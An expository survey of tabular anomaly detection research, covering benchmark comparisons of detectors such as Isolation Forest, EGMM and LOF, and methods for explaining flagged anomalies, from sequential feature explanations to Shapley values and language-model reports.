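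At a significance level of 0.05, only 24% of the benchmarks would have failed by AUC, but that level is too lenient when eight detectors are each tested. If their results were independent, at least one would pass about a third of the time on a benchmark where none could do better than guessing. At 0.001, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

The detectors may have been useful even on the half of the collection where they failed, because a detector needs a higher AUC to pass when anomalies are rarer. With six anomalies among 6,000 points, it needs an AUC of about 0.84, while with 600 it needs only about 0.54. A detector with an AUC of 0.80 would therefore fail the first test and easily pass the second. This probably explains much of why 73% of the benchmarks with 0.1% anomalies failed by AUC, but only 25% of those with 10% anomalies did.

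The group discarded the failed benchmarks before calculating averages. Where anomalies are very rare, this leaves only benchmarks on which some detector did extremely well, so rare anomalies look easier to find than they are. Emmott and colleagues noticed that the remaining benchmarks were relatively easy and attributed this to the greater variance of results when there are few anomalies. The averages that follow cover only benchmarks that at least one detector could handle, so they somewhat overstate the detectors' performance.

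### The ranking of the detectors

AUC cannot exceed 1, and lift has a different upper limit on each benchmark, so the group averaged log(AUC / (1 − AUC)) and log(lift) instead of the raw values. The following table shows these averages converted back to AUC and lift, in that order.

| Detector | All benchmarks | No noise features | Most noise features | Clustered anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
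| Isolation Forest | 0.75 / 3.0 | 0.79 / 3.2 | 0.69 / 2.7 | 0.68 / 1.7 |
| EGMM | 0.72 / 2.5 | 0.79 / 3.4 | 0.61 / 1.7 | 0.67 / 1.6 |
| LOF | 0.72 / 2.5 | 0.76 / 3.0 | 0.65 / 2.1 | 0.68 / 1.7 |
| RKDE | 0.72 / 2.5 | 0.81 / 3.2 | 0.63 / 2.0 | 0.67 / 1.7 |
| ABOD | 0.72 / 2.5 | 0.80 / 3.6 | 0.61 / 1.6 | 0.74 / 2.1 |
| LODA | 0.70 / 2.5 | 0.75 / 2.8 | 0.64 / 2.2 | 0.64 / 1.5 |
| One-class SVM | 0.64 / 2.4 | 0.64 / 2.5 | 0.64 / 2.3 | 0.51 / 1.3 |
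| SVDD | 0.54 / 1.3 | 0.50 / 1.3 | 0.58 / 1.4 | 0.51 / 1.1 |

Isolation Forest leads on both measures overall, and five other detectors follow close together. Its lead depends on the noise features, which are added columns that carry no information about which points are anomalies. RKDE, ABOD and EGMM do slightly better than Isolation Forest without these columns but fall well behind it at the highest noise level. Three of the four noise levels in the collection add such columns, so the overall average favours a detector that copes with them. Emmott and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would have looked very different without noise features.

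This robustness was unexpected. The inventors of Isolation Forest had warned that it might fail when only a few of many features matter, because its random cuts would mostly use irrelevant ones. Its AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the other detectors' AUCs fell further, except for those of the two support vector methods, which started much lower.

ABOD was clearly best on clustered anomalies (those with a clusteredness above 0.25 in the table). LOF came second by AUC, barely ahead of Isolation Forest. Emmott and colleagues suggest that ABOD and LOF benefit from accounting for the density around each point. They recommend Isolation Forest for general use and for features of unknown quality, density estimation or ABOD for features the user trusts, and ABOD or LOF for tightly clustered anomalies.

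The one-class SVM and SVDD did worst. Emmott and colleagues say they did their best to tune both but could not get competitive results. They conclude that these detectors are hard to configure but not necessarily poor. They still consider difficulty of use a fair reason not to recommend a detector.

### Which dataset mattered more than which detector

To compare the influence of the detector with that of the data, the group fitted a linear regression that predicts each run's score from the detector, the motherset and the four dimensions. The group then removed one predictor at a time and recorded the drop in *R*², the share of the variation in scores that the regression explains.

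| Removed from the model | Fall in *R*², AUC | Fall in *R*², lift |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0.051 | 0.037 |
| Motherset | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| All four dimensions | 0.180 | 0.402 |
| Relative frequency alone | 0.071 | 0.227 |
| Point difficulty alone | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Clusteredness alone | 0.011 | 0.038 |
| Feature irrelevance alone | 0.019 | 0.010 |

The full model had an *R*² of 0.50 for AUC and 0.64 for lift. Leaving out the motherset reduced the explained variation in AUC by nearly five times as much as leaving out the detector did.

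Emmott and colleagues also claim that the motherset matters more than all four dimensions together. Their figures support this for AUC (0.240 for the motherset against 0.180 for the dimensions) but contradict it for lift (0.119 against 0.402), where relative frequency alone outweighs the motherset. Part of the reason is probably that lift can vary far more when anomalies are rare, regardless of the detector. A perfect ranking has a lift of about 10 when 10% of the points are anomalies, but about 420 when there are six anomalies among 6,000 points.

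The small effect of the detector comes mostly from the two support vector methods, which account for about three quarters of the variation among the eight detectors' average AUC scores on the transformed scale. If only the other six were compared, the choice of detector would explain well under 1% of the variation in results.

The choice of detector can still matter in a particular case, because the regression estimates one average effect for each detector and the best detector may differ from one dataset to another. When the group let the effects of the detector and the dimensions vary between mothersets, and the effects of the dimensions vary between detectors, *R*² rose to 0.73 for AUC and 0.80 for lift. Results therefore seem to depend a good deal on how well the detector suits the data.

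### A rigged comparison and a trivial detector

The group also showed how easily the choice of test data can change which detector ranks first. Under the heading "Mothersets Selected for Dubious Reasons", it recalculated the averages using only the benchmarks from four mothersets (abalone, particle, wine and year prediction). RKDE then had the highest AUC (0.70), LODA had the highest lift (2.7), and Isolation Forest came third on both. An author who wanted to promote RKDE or LODA could have used these four datasets and reported only the measure that favored it. Emmott and colleagues do not suspect that such dishonesty is common, but they think a lucky choice of datasets may have contributed to some published successes.

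Their other check was the trivial detector, which scores each point by its distance from the average of the data. They had seen a published detector praised for its results at a setting where, by their analysis, it did little more than measure that distance.

By the geometric mean of the ratios, Isolation Forest beat the trivial detector by about 11% in AUC and 36% in average precision. EGMM, the next best detector by AUC, beat the trivial detector by 8%, and the one-class SVM scored about 10% below it. The AUC percentages understate the advantage because a random ranking already scores 0.5. An improvement from 0.68 to 0.75 raises the AUC by about 10%, but it raises the margin above chance by nearly 40%. Still, Emmott and colleagues conclude that most detectors measure roughly the same quantity and are often only marginally better than a trivial solution.

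### Two larger comparisons

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) was the first large follow-up. It tested 30 algorithms on 57 datasets in 98,436 experiments. Fourteen of the algorithms used no labels, seven used a few, and nine were ordinary supervised classifiers. Ding and colleagues count 11 of the 57 datasets as coming from the Oregon State collection, so the comparison is not fully independent of that work. Ten others are new and consist of images and texts that a neural network converted into tables of numbers.

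Ding and colleagues ran 14 detectors on 2,446 datasets in 2026, adding 800 synthetic ones to their two collections of real data. They trained the detectors on nominal points only, whereas the Oregon State detectors worked on data with the anomalies mixed in. They also averaged each detector's results over several settings, so that careful tuning could not decide the outcome.

Both comparisons confirmed the warnings about unsuitable test data. Ding and colleagues report that on several *ADBench* datasets, including a yeast dataset, most detectors do little better than chance, with an AUC below 0.60. On others, such as a breast cancer dataset, most detectors exceed 0.90. In their own screening, Ding and colleagues keep a dataset only if a supervised classifier can separate the anomalies from the nominal points with an AUC of at least 0.60. This seems an improvement on the 2016 procedure, because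 the choice of datasets no longer depends on the detectors being tested.

### Isolation Forest loses its lead

In 2022, Han and colleagues compared detectors on 57 datasets and found that, among those that work without labels, none was statistically better than all the others. CBLOF, which groups the points into clusters and measures each point's distance from the large clusters, did best on average. This agreed with the 2016 impression that the leading detectors perform about equally well, though 57 datasets may be too few to reveal modest differences.

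With 2,446 datasets, Ding and colleagues did find clear differences between detectors. Isolation Forest did worst of the seven classical detectors, with an average rank of 9.6 out of 14 by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision. EGMM did best of the seven, at 4.9. The recommendation of Isolation Forest therefore no longer holds as a general rule.

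Differences between the studies make the reversal less dramatic. Isolation Forest did especially badly on the synthetic datasets, with an average rank of 12.0, but only slightly worse than the next classical detector on the real ones. Ding and colleagues grew its trees on samples of 64 to 256 points, whereas 2,048 had worked best at Oregon State. Training only on nominal points probably also favours EGMM, because anomalies in the training data can raise the estimated density around themselves. Ding and colleagues also didn't add noise features, which were the main source of Isolation Forest's lead in 2016. The narrower recommendation to use Isolation Forest when the quality of the features is unknown may still hold.

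Isolation Forest has kept one practical advantage, its speed. EGMM was relatively slow, and Ding and colleagues limited it to 50,000 points and 200 features on their real datasets.

### The advice for particular conditions

EGMM's later success is consistent with the 2016 advice to use density estimation when the features are good. ABOD's case is unsettled because Ding and colleagues did not include it.

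The advice on clustered anomalies needs qualifying. Han and colleagues created four kinds of artificial anomaly from models of real nominal data. LOF did significantly better than the other unsupervised detectors on local anomalies, which deviate only from their immediate surroundings. It did poorly on clustered anomalies, where the one-class SVM, one of the two weakest detectors in 2016, did best.

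The number of neighbours may explain the reversal for LOF. With 180 neighbours, LOF compares a point in a cluster of 30 anomalies with many points outside the cluster, so the point looks isolated. With the usual setting of about 20, all its neighbours can be anomalies from the same cluster, and then it looks ordinary. Han and colleagues also moved their clusters well away from the nominal points, whereas the Oregon State clusters were neighbouring points from a real class that might lie close to the nominal ones.

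The one-class SVM's better results in a later comparison support the group's caution about blaming the detector. Ding and colleagues found that it had an average rank of 6.4 across 16 settings on the datasets with fraud, faults and similar anomalies, ahead of LOF, Isolation Forest and a simple nearest-neighbour detector. But it did badly on the synthetic data, so its reputation for being erratic is partly deserved.

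Han and colleagues confirmed that irrelevant features and duplicated anomalies make detection harder. When half of the features were irrelevant, some detectors without full labels lost up to 10% of their AUC. When the researchers duplicated the anomalies up to six times, unsupervised detectors lost a median of 16%, probably because the copies no longer looked rare. The performance of detectors with labels hardly changed.

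### Have newer detectors moved beyond simple ones?

Neural networks trained separately on each dataset have generally disappointed. Han and colleagues found that some performed worse than older, simpler detectors. Ding and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about four newer networks and blame their sensitivity to settings. They could test only five random combinations of settings for each network. Röchner and colleagues wrote in 2025 that progress in the field seems to be stagnating, with only minor differences between established baselines and new algorithms.

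A 2024 comparison closely resembles the story of the trivial detector. Among 24 methods tested on the *ADBench* datasets, Diffusion Time Estimation (DTE) came first and a nearest-neighbour detector from 2000 came second. DTE adapts the approach of neural networks that generate images by removing noise step by step, and it estimates how much noise would turn an ordinary point into the one observed. The nearest-neighbour detector scores a point by its distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour.

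Ding and colleagues worked through the mathematics to find out why. If the noise is Gaussian, the most likely amount added to a point depends mainly on the point's distance from the data. The simplest version of DTE estimates this amount from the average squared distance to the *k* nearest neighbours, so it ranks points exactly as a classical distance-based detector does. Ding and colleagues infer that the anomalies in *ADBench* mostly stand out in many features at once, as if someone had added random noise to ordinary points. This supports the 2016 complaint that very simple methods can do well on popular test data, although the simple method here is distance to neighbours, not distance from the mean.

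Pretrained detectors are the best evidence of progress since then. Their developers train a neural network once, on many synthetic datasets. A user gives the network a sample of nominal points from a new dataset and the points to score, and it returns the scores without further training or tuning. Across all 2,446 datasets, one such detector, OutFormer, significantly outperformed each of the other 13, but its average rank of 4.8 was barely ahead of EGMM's 4.9.

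TabPFN-OD, which also performed strongly, adapts a pretrained prediction model. It predicts each feature from the others and averages the errors. One of Oregon State's detectors in the insider-threat trials used the same idea.

The size of the advance depends on the data. On the relabelled classification problems, which most resemble the Oregon State benchmarks, OutFormer and EGMM were statistically indistinguishable. OutFormer's lead was clearer on fraud, faults and similar anomalies. The synthetic datasets may favour pretrained detectors because they resemble the kinds of data those detectors were trained on. Ding and colleagues make this point about TabPFN-OD for two of the three kinds of synthetic data. Four of the five researchers also developed OutFormer, so an independent replication would be valuable.

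*How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) still describes four older detectors (Isolation Forest, LOF, the one-class SVM and the nearest-neighbour detector) as competitive baselines. Detectors that work without labels also have plenty of room for improvement. Ding and colleagues found that a standard supervised classifier consistently beat OutFormer on their real datasets, so the features evidently contain information about the anomalies that even the best of these detectors does not use.

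All of these comparisons use tables whose rows are independent of each other. Emmott and colleagues excluded time series, and Han and colleagues treat time-series benchmarks as a separate field, so the rankings may not hold for time series.

### Choosing a detector for new data

If the best detector depends on the dataset, it would help to predict which one will suit a new dataset. Normally a developer would compare candidates on labelled examples, but here there are none. Zhao, Rossi and Akoglu (2020), in *Automating Outlier Detection via Meta-Learning*, used results on older datasets instead. Their system, MetaOD, chooses among 302 candidates, which are eight detectors with various settings:

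1. Run all 302 candidates on a collection of labelled datasets and record their average precision in a table, with a row for each dataset and a column for each candidate.
2. Describe each dataset by measurements that need no labels, such as its skewness or how widely Isolation Forest's scores spread on it.
3. Find a short list of numbers for each dataset and each candidate such that multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up the results reproduces the order of the candidates in each row.
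4. For a new dataset, estimate its list from the measurements in step 2 and choose the candidate with the highest predicted performance.

Online shops use similar mathematics to recommend products to a new customer on the basis of what similar customers liked.

Zhao and colleagues tested MetaOD on 100 of the Oregon State benchmarks, five from each of the 20 mothersets. Its mean average precision was about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for always using Isolation Forest, a statistically significant gain of 32%. But the training data for each test benchmark included others from the same motherset. A much simpler method, which used the detector that had done best on the most similar dataset, did almost as well, with no significant difference. This confirms that knowing where the data come from is very informative, but a user with entirely new data lacks that advantage.

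A second test, on 62 unrelated datasets, was closer to that situation. MetaOD still had the best average results, but its lead over Isolation Forest was no longer statistically significant. The detectors it chose performed about as well as the 58th best of the 302 candidates for each dataset, compared with the fourth best in the first test. The abstract's claim of a significant improvement over Isolation Forest therefore holds only for the Oregon State benchmarks. Automatic selection looks feasible when the collection already includes a similar dataset, but much less certain otherwise.

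A few labels may help more than a better choice of detector. Han and colleagues found that most algorithms designed to learn from a few labels beat the best unsupervised detector when just 1% of the anomalies in the training data were labelled, while ordinary supervised classifiers mostly needed 10%. But on three of the four kinds of artificial anomaly, most algorithms with labels did worse than the unsupervised detector best suited to that kind. The labelled anomalies also came from the same datasets as the test anomalies, so the experiment provides little evidence about kinds of anomaly that nobody has seen before. In practice, someone also has to identify the first anomalies before there are any labels to learn from.

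## How sequential feature explanations are computed

Analysts overlook some of the true anomalies that a detector flags, partly because most detectors don't show which of the many features to examine first. In 2015, Siddiqui and colleagues tried to reduce these misses.

A sequential feature explanation gives the analyst an order in which to look at the features. The 2019 journal version of the paper adds a formal objective and an exact search method. It credits both DARPA and the Future of Life Institute, so the Institute's grant eventually supported some of the work on explanations.

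### The explanation and its measure

A sequential feature explanation (SFE) is an ordered list of features for one flagged point. The analyst first sees only the value of the first feature. If that is not enough to judge the point, the analyst also sees the second value, and so on. The minimum feature prefix (MFP) is the number of features the analyst must see, in this order, to recognise the point as an anomaly. For example, if a document thief's record has 100 features and the analyst recognises the theft after seeing the third, the MFP is 3.

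Measuring an explanation's quality by its MFP assumes that the analyst's effort grows with the number of features shown. Siddiqui and colleagues also assume that an analyst with all the features and enough time would reach the right verdict, so the explanation only has to help them reach it sooner. They expect analysts to consult other information too, and hope that a short list of features will direct them to the right files or colleagues.

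The MFP is defined only for true anomalies, since a harmless point contains no anomaly for the analyst to recognize. An SFE may not help the analyst clear a harmless point any faster. Siddiqui and colleagues leave explanations for false alarms to future work. This gap is considerable because the insider-threat trials showed that false alarms can take up most of an analyst's day.

### A detector that can ignore features

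Ordering the features requires measuring how unusual a point looks when only some of its features are visible, so Siddiqui and colleagues work with density-based detectors. Let *f(S)* be the fitted marginal density at the flagged point, which is the density over only the features in the set *S*. Computing it generally means integrating the full density over all values of the missing features, which is slow or impossible for many models.

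Gaussian mixtures avoid the problem. Each cloud in the mixture has a mean for every feature and a covariance matrix, a table of how the features vary together. To ignore a feature, we delete its mean and its row and column in the matrix. What remains is the exact Gaussian for the other features, and the marginal density of the mixture is

*f(S)* = *w*₁*g*₁*(S)* + *w*₂*g*₂*(S)* + …,

where *g*₁*(S)* is the first cloud's density over the features in *S*, and *w*₁ is its weight in the mixture.

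The paper's detector is a version of EGMM, the ensemble of Gaussian mixtures from the benchmark study. It is built by fitting 45 mixtures, 15 each with three, four and five clouds, discarding any that fit poorly, and averaging the rest. Averaging protects against the fitting procedure settling on a poor solution for a single mixture, and against choosing the wrong number of clouds, since the right number isn't known in advance. The average is itself a Gaussian mixture, with up to 180 clouds, so the formula still applies.

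The explanation methods work with any detector that can score a point on an arbitrary subset of its features, not just detectors based on Gaussians. When the marginals have no exact formula, Siddiqui and colleagues suggest approximating them by random sampling.

### Four ways to order the features

The first two algorithms follow from a simple model of the analyst. Suppose the analyst believes that nominal points follow the fitted density *f*, and, knowing nothing about anomalies, that these are spread evenly over the whole space with density *u*. By Bayes' rule, after seeing the features in *S*, the analyst's odds that the point is nominal are

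(prior odds) × *f(S)* / *u(S)*.

The analyst declares an anomaly when the odds fall below some threshold. Since *u* is constant, a lower *f(S)* makes the analyst more suspicious, so a good explanation should make *f(S)* small after showing as few features as possible.

The **independent marginal** method orders features by their individual densities, from lowest to highest. The **sequential marginal** method starts with the same feature, then repeatedly adds the feature that gives the lowest joint density with those already chosen.

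The dropout methods score a feature by how much more normal the point looks without it. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko used this idea in 2008 to explain classifiers. **Independent dropout** removes each feature in turn from the full set and ranks the features by how much their removal raises the point's density. **Sequential dropout** permanently removes the feature whose removal raises the density most, then repeats the search among the remaining features.

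In the following table, *E* is the set of features already chosen, *R* is the set of remaining features, and *A* is the set of all *n* features. The last column gives the approximate number of marginal densities needed to choose the first *k* features.

| Method | Rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent marginal | Sort by *f({j})*, lowest first | *n* |
| Sequential marginal | Add the *j* in *R* with the lowest *f(E + j)* | *kn* |
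| Independent dropout | Sort by *f(A − j)* − *f(A)*, highest first | *n* |
| Sequential dropout | Take the *j* in *R* with the highest *f(R − j)* | *kn* |

The formula for sequential dropout has inconsistent indices in both versions of the paper, so the table gives the rule implied by the description of the method as a dual of sequential marginal.

Choosing the first ten of 100 features requires computing 100 marginals with the independent marginal method and 955 with the sequential marginal method. Checking every set of ten features would require about 17 trillion. The dropout methods need similar numbers of marginals to the corresponding marginal methods, but each marginal usually involves nearly all the features and so takes longer to compute.

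*f(S)* can safely replace the ratio *f(S)*/*u(S)* only if *u* is the same for all the sets being compared, which requires features with similar ranges. Otherwise the order of the features depends on their units. For example, recording a feature in millimetres instead of centimetres makes its values ten times as large and its density a tenth as large, so it moves up the list even though the point is the same. The benchmarks largely avoid this problem because every feature in the mothersets has a variance of one.

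### A worked example

Suppose that a detector has fitted a single Gaussian to three features of an employee's day, namely documents opened (1), hours logged in (2) and emails sent (3). Each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The first two have a correlation of 0.9, because people who are logged in for longer open more documents, and the third is independent of both. The flagged point is (2.0, −1.0, 1.8), so this employee opened far more documents than average during a shorter day than average, and also sent a lot of email. The marginal densities are:

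| Features considered | Density at the point |
|---|---|
| Documents | 0.054 |
| Hours | 0.242 |
| Emails | 0.079 |
| Documents and hours | 0.000000000054 |
| Documents and emails | 0.0043 |
| Hours and emails | 0.019 |
| All three | 0.0000000000043 |

The density for documents and hours is tiny because the two are correlated. For someone at 2.0 on documents, the model predicts 1.8 on hours, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. The actual value of −1.0 is more than six standard deviations below that.

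- Independent marginal sorts 0.054, 0.079 and 0.242, which gives the order **1, 3, 2**. Hours come last because a short day is unremarkable in itself.
- Sequential marginal also starts with documents. Adding emails would lower the density to 0.0043, but adding hours lowers it by a factor of a billion, so the order is **1, 2, 3**.
- Independent dropout compares what is left after each removal. The density is 0.019 without documents, 0.0043 without hours and still almost zero without emails, because the odd combination remains. The order is **1, 2, 3**.
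- Sequential dropout removes documents first, which also breaks up the odd combination. Of the two features left, removing emails leaves hours at 0.242, and removing hours leaves emails at 0.079. Emails therefore come second, and the order is **1, 3, 2**.

Two of the methods thus show the suspicious combination after two features, and the other two show it only after all three. Sequential dropout takes interactions into account, but it produces the same order as independent marginal because, once it has removed one feature of an unusual pair, the other looks normal.

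Dropout also has difficulty with points that are unusual in several features at once, because the density stays low when any one of those features is removed. Siddiqui and colleagues observed that the differences between single features were often much smaller for dropout than for the marginal methods, which makes the crucial first choices less reliable. They recommend sequential marginal.

### Searching for the best order

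The 2019 version defines the best order of features. An analyst cannot use one fixed density threshold, because densities usually shrink as features are added. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore set the threshold by percentile. At a level of 1%, the modelled analyst declares an anomaly once the point's density on the visible features is among the lowest 1% in the dataset. The smallest prefix is the number of features the analyst needs to see to reach that threshold. Nobody knows the right level, so the objective is to minimize the average smallest prefix over several levels. Their experiments weighted the levels from 1% to 10% equally.

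Suppose the data in the example follow the fitted Gaussian. At a level of 5%, the number of documents is just unusual enough by itself, so every method needs one feature. At 1%, the number of documents is no longer enough. Adding hours is easily enough, but adding emails is not, so sequential marginal and independent dropout need two features and the other methods need three. If these were the only two levels, sequential marginal and independent dropout would average 1.5 features and the other methods 2.

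Sequential marginal can also miss the best order, because each feature's place is fixed once it is chosen. If the point were (1.0, −1.0, 1.8), emails would be the most unusual single feature and would come first. At the 1% level the analyst would then have to see all three features, although documents and hours alone would be enough. Siddiqui and colleagues show that in cases like this the chosen order can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

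They also prove that finding the best order is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They start from the classic problem of choosing the fewest junctions in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. They turn each junction into a feature and build a density that falls to zero exactly when the chosen features cover all the links. A fast way to find the shortest explanation would therefore also solve the network problem quickly.

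The group's exact method, branch and bound, builds up partial lists of features. For each partial list, it records the score obtained by completing the list with sequential marginal and a lower bound on the score of any completion. It discards a partial list when this bound is no better than a score already found. The search starts from sequential marginal's answer, so its final score can never be worse. However, the extra searching brought no benefit when the group tested the explanations on simulated analysts.

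### What existed before

Most earlier work on explaining outliers looked for a set of features in which a given point stands out. Vinh and co-authors list six names for this task, including "outlying aspects mining" and "object explanation". OAMiner, one method for it, looks for the set in which the point's density ranks lowest among all the points. Unlike raw densities, ranks don't depend on units or on the number of features. A set can show directly that several features belong together, whereas an SFE adds them one by one.

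Siddiqui and colleagues object that these methods do not take the detector into account. The methods explain why a point is unusual by their own standard, which may be unrelated to why the detector flagged it. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose fraud detector flags credit card payments that are very large or made in new places, while the explanation method reports that the payment was made at midnight. Still, explaining the data alone is the only option when a human expert identified the anomaly or the detector's design is confidential.

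Another approach was to build the explanation into the detector. *Local Outlier Detection with Interpretation* (Dang, Micenková and colleagues, 2013) introduced LODI, which both finds outliers and interprets them. Anyone who wants LODI's explanations has to adopt it as their detector, whereas an SFE can be added to any density-based detector already in use.

The classifier methods that inspired dropout gave each feature a relevance score, which can also be used to order the features. They usually relied on the probability a classifier assigns to a class, which an anomaly detector does not produce. None of them revealed features to a person step by step, so they offered no natural way to measure how much an analyst had to read.

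In *Why is this an anomaly?*, Mokoena, Celik and Marivate (2022) kept the ordered list but computed it differently. Their best method repeatedly fits a support vector machine and drops the feature that contributes least, building the list from last to first. They report that it outperformed the best Oregon State method.

### LIME and other local approximations

Researchers soon applied two general tools for explaining machine learning models, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), to anomaly detection. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a point and scores each one with the model. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to the closest copies, and uses the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

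In the worked example, with negative log density as the anomaly score, LIME's coefficients for very small changes would be about +15.3 for documents, −14.7 for hours and +1.8 for emails. The signs show that fewer documents or a longer day would make the point look more normal. An SFE leaves out the direction and size of the effect. LIME also works for detectors without marginal densities.

The method's weakness is that it relies on altered copies. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2020) point out in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI* that artificial points may fall where real data never do, which can make explanations unstable and casts doubt on what they mean. They add that users who don't understand the method's assumptions shift their distrust from the model to its explanation.

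A related technique, integrated gradients, adds up the score's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference point to the flagged point. Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, report that their version attributed anomalies to the wrong features significantly less often than the alternatives they tested. The technique requires a suitable reference point and a score that changes smoothly with the features.

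### Shapley values

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For anomalies, the features are the team and the anomaly score is the amount to divide. Let *v(S)* be the score when only the features in *S* are present. The share of feature *i* among *n* features is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v(S + i)* − *v(S)*],

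where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. This is the feature's average contribution over all possible orders of revealing the features, while an SFE commits to a single order.

When *v* is the negative logarithm of the marginal density, documents contribute 2.9 if revealed before hours and 22.2 if revealed after, so their share is the average, 12.6. The share of hours is 11.1 and that of emails is 2.5. The order is again 1, 2, 3, and the first two features account for most of the total score of 26.2. However, the shares don't show that documents and hours are suspicious mainly in combination.

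Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, discuss two practical problems with computing Shapley values. The first is that the number of terms doubles with every added feature, so larger problems require random sampling. The second is how to score a point with some features missing when the detector requires all of them. Common solutions insert an average value or estimate what the missing values would typically be, but typical values are hard to estimate around an abnormal point. Takeishi and Kawahara instead give the missing features nearby values that make the anomaly score as low as possible, so whatever score remains must come from the features that are present. With further shortcuts, they consider the method practical for 100 to 500 features.

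Methods based on Shapley values extended feature explanations to detectors for which marginal densities are not readily available. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) applied one such method, SHAP, to autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress each point and try to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly, but a distorted feature can also spoil the reconstruction of features correlated with it, so the features with the largest errors are not always the distorted ones. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019) deliberately altered features in a test on PCA, a simpler detector, and found that Shapley values identified the altered features more often than raw errors did.

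Shapley values can also point to the wrong feature. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) studied how to find which of several sensors an attacker has tampered with, using the same logarithmic score as above. It proved that when the sensors are independent, a sensor's Shapley value amounts to the score of that sensor alone. Ranking by Shapley value then gives exactly the independent marginal order but takes far more computation. For some pairs of correlated sensors, the paper found that as an attack on the second sensor grew stronger, the probability of wrongly identifying the first as the target approached 1.

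To see why, suppose in the worked example that documents are exactly average and an attacker pushes hours to −10. Documents still receive a share of 107 out of 264, because the pair is so improbable. Both marginal methods would correctly put hours first.

However, these methods would not always put the faulty feature first. In the original example, a faulty clock might have recorded hours as −1.0 for an employee who in fact worked a long day. All four Oregon State methods and the Shapley value would still put documents first, even though hours was the faulty feature. As Takeishi and Kawahara note, a rigorous search for the source of an anomaly requires a causal model of the system, which a fitted density does not provide.

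### Methods for Isolation Forest

Isolation Forest fits no density, so the four algorithms do not apply to it directly. Its random cuts provide another kind of evidence, because a feature that helps to isolate a point quickly is probably one in which the point is unusual. Carletti and colleagues turned this into a method called Local-DIFFI. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2021) gives the calculation:

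1. In each tree, find the depth *h* at which the point ends up, and compute 1/*h* − 1/*h*max, where *h*max is the greatest depth allowed.
2. Add this amount to the total of each feature used along the path.
3. Divide each feature's total by the number of times it was used.

With a maximum depth of eight, a point isolated after two cuts adds 0.375 to the credit of each feature on its path, and a point that reaches the bottom adds nothing. A feature that is on a short path by chance gets the same credit as the feature that helped isolate the point, so the method relies on averaging over many trees.

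*Why Are You Weird?* (2021) assigns credit more directly, by measuring how much each feature shortens the path. Both methods use the detector's own structure and need no artificial points. The 2021 study of machine faults found Local-DIFFI comparable to SHAP and orders of magnitude faster. However, neither method transfers to other detectors. Both also score features separately, so an analyst would not learn that a short day matters only because of the documents.

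All of these methods explain one point at a time, so an analyst may get a different list of features for every case. *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies* (2021) proposes choosing one small set of features that can predict the detector's output for all points, including new ones. This gives the analyst less to read and avoids recomputing an explanation for each point, but a rare kind of anomaly may depend on a feature outside the set.

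### Explanations written by language models

Recent systems explain anomalies in sentences instead of lists or scores. *AnomalyExplainerBot* (Balasubramanian, Kankanamge and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot for security analysts that finds anomalies in computer logs and writes reports on them. The reports draw on the language model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of a text influences how the model processes the other parts. A written report can relate features to each other and suggest what to check next. An SFE for the worked example would only show "documents, hours, emails" with their values, and the analyst would have to notice the mismatch.

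Written explanations are harder to check because they make many more claims. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compared models' explanations of flagged activity with descriptions of the actual attacks. Average scores ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5, depending on the task. Another language model did the scoring, and two of the researchers rated a sample of 30 explanations by hand to check its scores. The results on accuracy are encouraging, but they cover only activity that the models had correctly flagged. They also measure whether an explanation matches the attack, not whether it gives the model's reasons for flagging the activity.

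An accurate explanation can still be useless. *AnomalyJev* (2026) checks explanations of anomalies in images claim by claim, and separates faithfulness (whether the claims are correct) from completeness. "An anomaly at the left of the image" may be faithful but tell an inspector very little. Across 11,586 explanations, a system called AnomalyGPT ranked first on faithfulness, largely because its template sentences contained few details that could be wrong. It also often reported anomalies that did not exist, which *AnomalyJev* does not check for. An SFE also makes hardly any claims that could be false, but the MFP penalises an SFE that puts the useful features last.

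Researchers disagree about whether a language model can explain its own verdicts. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer, and that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for such explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical test based on whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior on similar inputs, and reports that explanations do help. The two positions are partly compatible, since an explanation could improve predictions without describing the process that produced the answer.

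It may be safer to calculate the contributions first and have the language model only put them into words. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) does this for predictions in education. An automatic audit checks that the contributions in the text add up to the prediction, that every number comes from the calculation, and that the features mentioned are the influential ones. A report on the employee in the worked example could pass a similar audit if it gave the shares as 12.6, 11.1 and 2.5 and the total as 26.2. The audit would not catch errors in the shares themselves, such as blame assigned to a correlated but untouched sensor.

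## Testing the explanations on simulated and human analysts

Sequential feature explanations are meant to save analysts work, so the natural test is to count how many features an analyst needs to see before recognising an anomaly. Siddiqui and colleagues ran this test on a large scale, using a classifier in place of the analyst. Studies with real people are much smaller, and few measure whether explanations lead to better decisions.

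### Why nobody had measured them

Before 2015, researchers usually defended an explanation method by showing a few examples or plots. Some checked whether the explanations matched a known pattern, often in data they had generated themselves. Siddiqui and colleagues knew of no earlier method for numerically scoring any kind of anomaly explanation.

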